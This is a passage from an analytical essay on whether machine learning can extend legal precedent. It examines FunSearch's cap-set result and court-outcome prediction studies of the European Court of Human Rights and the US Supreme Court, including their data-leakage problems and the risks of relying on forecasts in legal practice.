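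Deakin and Markou answer by citing the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who warns against mistaking a mathematical simulation of legal judgment for judgment itself, which depends on people being able to contest any interpretation. This is a good reason to hesitate before giving a program a judge's powers, but it is much weaker evidence about what a program can do. A law clerk may reason well in a draft even though the draft has no authority until a judge adopts it.

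One problem with Volokh's test is that a program might pass it by writing either Lord Atkin's opinion or Lord Buckmaster's. The two reached opposite results, but competent lawyers could call both opinions sound. Doctors, by contrast, can often check a diagnosis against the later course of the disease.

### Language models and mathematics

The premise about language is now the hardest to use against machines. Language models learn through backpropagation to predict the next piece of a text, and they can write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, including legal arguments about facts that no court has considered. If language has the generative power that Deakin and Markou attribute to it, a program with a good command of language should have at least some of that power. Deakin and Markou could reply that words extend a precedent only when someone understands the purpose of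 the rule. That may be true, but it returns to the 2020 draft's position that the limit lies in the mind of the person using language, and it must again explain why training could not produce such a mind.

The premise about past data accurately describes how most training begins, but it does not follow that a model can only repeat what the data contain. Developers also train models by rewarding successful answers to problems, so a model learns from its own attempts as well as from texts people wrote.

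Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that learned systems can go beyond existing results. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023) worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points in a grid with no three in a line. Their system, FunSearch, had a language model write short programs that construct such sets, scored the results automatically, and gave the best programs back to the model to improve. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points. The largest known before had 496, so the model could not have copied the new set from its training data. A model fitted to past data can therefore help find something that mathematicians had not found. An argument that machine learning cannot do the equivalent in law has to rely on something particular to law.

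The most promising difference is in who decides whether an answer is right. A computer can test directly whether a set has three points in a line, and mathematicians can write whole proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result of such a check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem. Developers can also use these checks in training, by having a model make thousands of attempts and rewarding only those that pass. No program can check *Donoghue* in this way. Later courts took about half a century to settle what it stood for, and they were deciding what the law should be as well as what the earlier judges had meant. Bench-Capon likewise says that a judge's new rule has no independent "fact of the matter" to match.

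This makes forward-looking legal reasoning harder to train and much harder to measure. It doesn't show that only people can do it, since Lord Atkin also reasoned without a proof checker. Developers can still get feedback by asking experienced lawyers to rate a model's opinions and rewarding the ones the lawyers find convincing. But those ratings reflect what the profession already accepts, so in 1931 this method would probably have favoured opinions like Lord Buckmaster's.

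## What tests of court prediction show

Many tests of machine learning in law concern case outcomes, partly because anyone can check a forecast of who will win, while no computer can check whether a court extended a precedent correctly. Deakin and Markou treat forecasting as separate from their subject, but the tests bear on their premise that a model only fits patterns in past data. If that premise is right, a model's forecasts should get worse as the law becomes less like the law in those data.

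The meaning of an accuracy score depends on the text the program was given. In 2016 a program made headlines for predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, as Legal Futures reported in *The robot judge*. Its input came from judgments the court had already published and included the court's legal discussion, which sometimes states the verdict.

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, divide this work into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the result in the full text of a judgment, which helps researchers count how many eviction cases end in eviction. Outcome categorisation means working out the result from the text of a judgment with the result removed. Outcome forecasting means predicting the result using only information that existed before the court decided. Only forecasting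 bears directly on Deakin and Markou's doubt, because the other two tasks use judgments in which the court has already interpreted the law.

A program that works out a case's result from the judgment is categorising rather than forecasting, even if the result has been deleted from the text. Suppose an employer dismisses a woman for lateness, and she says her manager had agreed that she could start later. Before the hearing, her account conflicts with the employer's. If the tribunal believes her, its judgment will state as a fact that the manager agreed, and a program that reads this sentence has most of the answer. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) sets a task of this kind using UK employment tribunal decisions. A model reads the facts and claims, without explicit information about the outcome, and chooses between "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". The paper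 calls this prediction, but the facts come from decisions that tribunals had already made.

### Testing on later cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. For *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling downloaded the court's English-language judgments up to September 2017 and trained a separate model for each of nine articles of the Convention. The court finds a violation in most cases. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, a program that always predicted "violation" would have been right 88% of the time. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling therefore trained each model on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so that guessing would score about 50%.

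The models counted words and short phrases in the parts of each judgment that describe the procedure and the facts, gave each one a weight for or against a violation, and added up the weights. When the training and test cases came from the same mixture of years, average accuracy was 75%. It ranged from 61% for freedom of expression to 83% for two other articles.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling then tested whether a model trained on earlier cases could predict the outcomes of later ones. Only three articles had enough cases for this test: Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life).

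| Training and test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years mixed, same amount of training data as in the next two rows | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Trained on cases up to 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Trained on cases up to 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Trained on cases up to 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

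The fall from 76% to 68% is to be expected on Deakin and Markou's premise, and it is probably too large to be chance. The further fall to 66% could easily be chance, since each period had only 200 to 300 test cases. The 58% is weaker evidence than it looks that older cases become a poorer guide to new decisions, because ending the training data in 2005 also left the models with far fewer examples. For Article 8 the number fell from 350 to 144. The model's 46% on that article is about 26 right answers out of 56, a result that tossing a coin could easily produce.

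It is also unclear whether the judges had changed their reading of the Convention or people had brought new kinds of complaint under the same reading. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling point out that "correspondence", which Article 8 protects, meant something different 40 years ago. They did not compare the models with human forecasters, and lawyers who had stopped reading judgments in 2013 might also have become less accurate.

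The phrases with the largest weights were not legal grounds. For Article 2, the right to life, "Chechen Republic" counted towards a violation and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" against one. Some fragments with no obvious meaning, such as "the court of", also had large weights. In another experiment, the models were given only the judges' surnames and were still right 65% of the time, well above chance. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling conclude that the judges on the panel strongly influence the decision. They may be right, but a judge from the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate which country is accused and roughly when the case was heard. Researchers are still studying how much the judge matters, and *The Judge Variable* (2025) challenges prediction methods that ignore who is deciding.

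### Facts from before the decision

Even in the forward-in-time test, the models used text from finished judgments, so they were not forecasting. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling had argued that this made little difference, since the court lists the facts years before it decides. Medvedeva, whom the journal later named as having replied to Deakin and Markou's article, went on to test that assumption with other colleagues.

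The test was possible because the European Court "communicates" some applications to the accused government, often years before judgment. The Court publishes a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*, matched these summaries to the later decisions. They then trained models on two versions of the same cases, one with the early summary and the other with the facts from the later decision.

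Medvedeva and McBride (2023) report in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on the final text and 0.64 on the early summaries. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. Hindsight in the court's wording probably explains part of the gap, but the early summaries also contain less information because they leave out the government's side. The "no violation" group also included applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible. The court writes those up in a different kind of document, so a model trained on the final texts may have learned partly to tell the two kinds of document apart.

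Medvedeva and McBride looked for the same problem in the rest of the field. They reviewed 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Some reported 98% or 99% accuracy. Only 12 of the papers, about 7%, clearly used data that existed before the decision, and they reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. The study that reported 79% included data on weather and news trends, which may help a forecaster but could not appear in a judge's reasons.

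### The US Supreme Court

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) ran the largest of these forecasting tests in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the model only on earlier terms and simulated a forecast of whether the court would reverse each decision under review. The test covered about 28,000 decisions.

Their model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random part of the data, and the model averages their predictions. The inputs came from a database in which experts had coded each case. They included the justices' identities, the lower court, the subject of the case and the month of argument, but not the parties' legal arguments. Katz and colleagues added figures on past behaviour, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse. The model predicted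 each justice's vote and then counted the predicted votes.

Katz and colleagues' model predicted 70.2% of the outcomes correctly. Always guessing reversal, as lawyers who follow the court often recommend, would have been right 63% of the time over the last 35 terms of the study. It would have done badly in the nineteenth century, when the court usually affirmed. Guessing whichever result was more common in the previous ten terms was right 67.5% of the time, 2.7 percentage points less than the model. Katz and colleagues chose ten terms with hindsight, which makes this rule look better than it should, and over the last century of the study the model's lead was nearly five points. But the model's performance against the simple rules dipped under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, and Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the court itself had changed.

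The test gave the model two small advantages over a lawyer. Experts had coded the cases after the court decided them, so hindsight could have affected entries such as the subject of the case. The inputs also included the time between argument and decision, since quick decisions tend to be unanimous. Katz and colleagues fairly reply that a user can update this number while waiting for the decision, but a lawyer advising a client before the argument would not have it.

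The model also relied on a programmer's instruction to adjust to changes in the court's membership. In an ordinary term the program added five trees to its existing forest, but when a justice joined or left, it built a new forest. A programmer can write such an instruction because a change of membership is easy to see. A change in how the same nine people understand a statute is much harder to detect from outside, and Deakin and Markou's argument concerns this kind of change.

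In 2004 researchers reported that a statistical model had correctly predicted 75% of Supreme Court cases, against 59% for leading academics. The test covered a single term, and the same nine justices had sat together since 1994, which gave the model unusually steady conditions. The academics knew far more law, so the model probably did better because each justice's voting habits are more useful for forecasting than the legal arguments are, not because it was better at legal reasoning.

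### Language models

All the forecasts that Medvedeva and McBride counted date from August 2023 or earlier, so they don't show the limits of what a language model could do at the end of 2026. Measuring that presents a new difficulty, because language models are trained on a large part of the internet, including news reports and commentary about past judgments. If someone asks a current model to predict the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on Uber drivers, its answer may come from training data that reported the drivers' win. Giving the model only documents from before the ruling doesn't prevent this, because the result may already be in its weights.

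A fair test needs cases that courts decided after the model's training ended, and the model must not be able to search the web for the answers. Researchers could run such a test by collecting the documents in pending cases, recording the model's forecasts, and waiting for the judgments, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend. This is slow, and a newer model may well have replaced the tested one by the time the courts decide.

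Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model to decide an invented case. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had shown the opposite pattern. No real judgment existed that could have been in GPT-4o's training data, although accounts of the earlier experiment might have been.

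The result is evidence against the view that a language model cannot apply precedent to an unfamiliar case. It is weaker evidence against Deakin and Markou, who doubt that a model can extend precedents to facts those precedents did not cover. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Lord Buckmaster kept most closely to the settled cases and dissented, and a model that decides cases as GPT-4o did might have reached the same result. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, but failed. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and its successors may behave differently.

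### Average accuracy and cases that change the law

A model can have a good overall score and still get every case that matters most to Deakin and Markou wrong, because those cases are rare. Suppose that ten cases in a thousand change the law. A model could score 75% overall by getting all ten wrong and 750 of the other 990 right (75.8%), or by getting all ten right and 740 of the others (74.7%).

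Researchers would have to score the law-changing cases separately. This should be possible for the US Supreme Court, since the database that Katz and colleagues used also records when a decision formally altered a precedent. Their model's average accuracy of about 70% already reflects some success on hard cases, because the Court chooses most of its cases and tends to take disputes on which lower courts disagree. But the model relies on the justices' voting records, and would give the same forecast if the lawyers on both sides had made quite different arguments.

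As with the Uber ruling, a correct forecast of a landmark case would not give the court's reasons. McBride points out in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that an accurate answer is not evidence of reasoning, even on a task for which people need to reason. She also argues that the way such systems produce text has nothing to do with legal reasoning. Forecasting scores can neither support nor refute that stronger claim, because they don't show whether a forecaster can reason. A low score doesn't show an inability to reason, for example, since the academics who scored only 59% were presumably capable of legal reasoning.

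### Using forecasts in practice

A moderately accurate forecast can help a lawyer with a routine case if the lawyer knows how accurate it is. Suppose a program forecasts that a client will win £20,000. If such forecasts are right 90% of the time, the claim is worth about £18,000 before costs, and a settlement offer of £15,000 is too low. If they are right 65% of the time, the claim is worth £13,000 and the client should probably accept. A program that scores over 90% on finished judgments could easily score no higher than 65% on the documents a lawyer has before the hearing. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic website that forecasts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian tax cases from claims that users type in. Its developers had not trained or tested it on text from users.

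Lawyers could also use a well-tested program to find weaknesses in a draft. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) suggests that the program might show which features of a written argument are associated with losing. Lawyers could ignore the advice, so a mistake would do limited harm.

Forecasts are more dangerous for a client who wants to change the law. A program using the record before 1932 would have predicted that Mrs Donoghue would lose, and a cautious solicitor might have given up. COHUBICOL warns that prediction may lead lawyers to plan around factors other than the legal merits. If lawyers everywhere drop the claims that a program marks as hopeless, then on Deakin's account of legal evolution, courts will also have fewer new versions of the law to choose from.

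Courts have less reason than lawyers to rely on forecasts, though McBride reports that senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed prediction systems. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that prediction programs might reduce judges' errors in the long run. They argue that this would take major technical advances and a change in what people want from judges, who now aim for justice in the particular case rather than a low error rate. They think a judge deciding an individual case could learn something from a program's explanation but not from its prediction. That seems right, because a judge who hears that similar claims fail 70% of the time still doesn't know whether this claim is one of the other 30%. Medvedeva and McBride add that an explanation would have to be grounded in law, concern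 a future judgment and pass a test of its soundness. In 2023 they knew of no prediction system that met all three conditions.

Judges who followed forecasts would also make the forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a program correctly predicts what judges would decide on their own in 70% of cases. If the judges follow its forecast in half of the remaining cases, its measured accuracy rises to 85% without any improvement to the program. The next version is then trained on those judgments and will predict the courts more easily. Medvedeva and McBride, citing Bench-Capon, warn that the law might stagnate in this way.
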